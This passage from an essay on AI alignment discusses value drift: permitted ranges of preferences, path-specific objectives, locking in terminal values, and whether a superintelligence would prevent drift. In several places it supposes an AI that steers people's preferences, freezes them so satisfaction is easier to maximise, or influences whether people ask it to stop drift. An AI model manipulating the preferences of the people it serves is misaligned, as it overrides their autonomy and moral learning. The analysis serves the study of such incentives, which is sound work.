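A third possibility is to limit which values the AI serves without restricting the values people hold. If the residents moved outside the range, the AI would serve the nearest values inside it, so it would gain nothing from their movement beyond the edge. But it could still gain by steering them within the range, and anyone outside it would, like Derek, have an AI working for an ambition they no longer had.

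An AI might also keep people's preferences at one point inside the range. If a city spends ten years building concert halls and its residents then decide they want quiet, much of the work is lost. An AI that maximises satisfaction over a century would do better if residents never changed their minds, so they might be allowed to change but never do so. To prevent this, designers would have to value continued moral learning enough to accept some loss of efficiency.

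A permitted range of preferences seems more useful as a backstop than as the main safeguard. Path-specific objectives aim to give an AI no credit for changing people's preferences, and a range could limit the damage if that safeguard fails. By itself, a range reduces what the AI can gain by changing preferences but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Is it wrong to lock in basic values?

Some people think the search for a range is unnecessary because locking in the right values would do no harm. They distinguish *terminal* values, which people hold for their own sake, from *instrumental* ones, which serve another aim. To tell which kind a value is, you keep asking why someone wants something until they answer "I just want it".

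On this view, learning facts should change only instrumental values. Suppose a man wants all human beings to flourish but ignores one ethnic group because he believes its members aren't fully human. He gets to know some of them, realises he was wrong, and starts to care about them. His terminal value has stayed the same, even though his values seem to have improved, because he has only corrected a factual mistake. An AI that had locked in his concern for all human beings would have reached the same conclusion, perhaps sooner. Lock-in would prevent only changes in terminal values, and since no new fact could justify those changes, preventing them would be no loss.

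This is a good answer to the claim that lock-in would have preserved every past injustice. Many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, which better information would have undermined. But better information would not have changed the mind of a slave owner who understood that his slaves were human and cared more about his own wealth. Locking in his terminal values would have preserved his indifference to them.

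The reply also assumes that people's terminal values can be identified. Thirst looks instrumental, since we need water to live, but a dying man may ask for a last drink that can't prolong his life. People also change drives that seem basic. Some take Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, because they want to be healthier or slimmer. Defenders of lock-in can say this shows that hunger was never terminal for these people. That may be true, but then an AI couldn't have discovered their terminal values just by noting what they craved.

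Some people have terminal values about changing their terminal values. A Christian, for example, may want to become a better Christian for its own sake, not just to avoid hell. Defenders of lock-in accept an exception for people who value the process of change itself, but they suspect that most people who say they do really value learning new facts. If they are wrong, the exception may be large, because many people want to become better people. Recording that wish without fixing what "better" means would also bring back the problem of drift.

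At the other extreme, some people don't see drift as a danger. They point out that everyone's present values result partly from accidents of birth and experience, and that clinging to them may mean refusing to learn. But a value can be worth keeping even if it arose by chance. A woman who met her husband because she missed a train still has good reason not to take a pill that would make her indifferent to him.

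A different objection is that an aligned superintelligence would foresee the danger and act to prevent it. If humans can predict that a long series of approved steps may end in disaster, a far more intelligent AI can too. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, make the world better by people's present standards, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and switch itself off. It could presumably think of something better, so on this argument the future should go at least that well.

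The AI could warn people about drift in their values before it begins, even if it can't predict the direction. Similarly, the direction of a random walk is unpredictable, but we can calculate that the typical distance from the start after 10,000 steps is 100 steps. If people asked the AI to prevent the drift, it might help them design a better limit than any that humans have proposed.

Whether the AI would act on its prediction depends on its goal. An AI that serves the present generation's wishes about the distant future would try to prevent the drift, but the most reliable way to do so would be to fix those wishes permanently, as in Wei Dai's third formula. An AI that serves whatever people want at each moment could have no reason of its own to object, because it expects to satisfy people as fully after the drift as before it. It would help prevent the drift only if the people it served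 at the time asked it to, and it could influence whether they asked.
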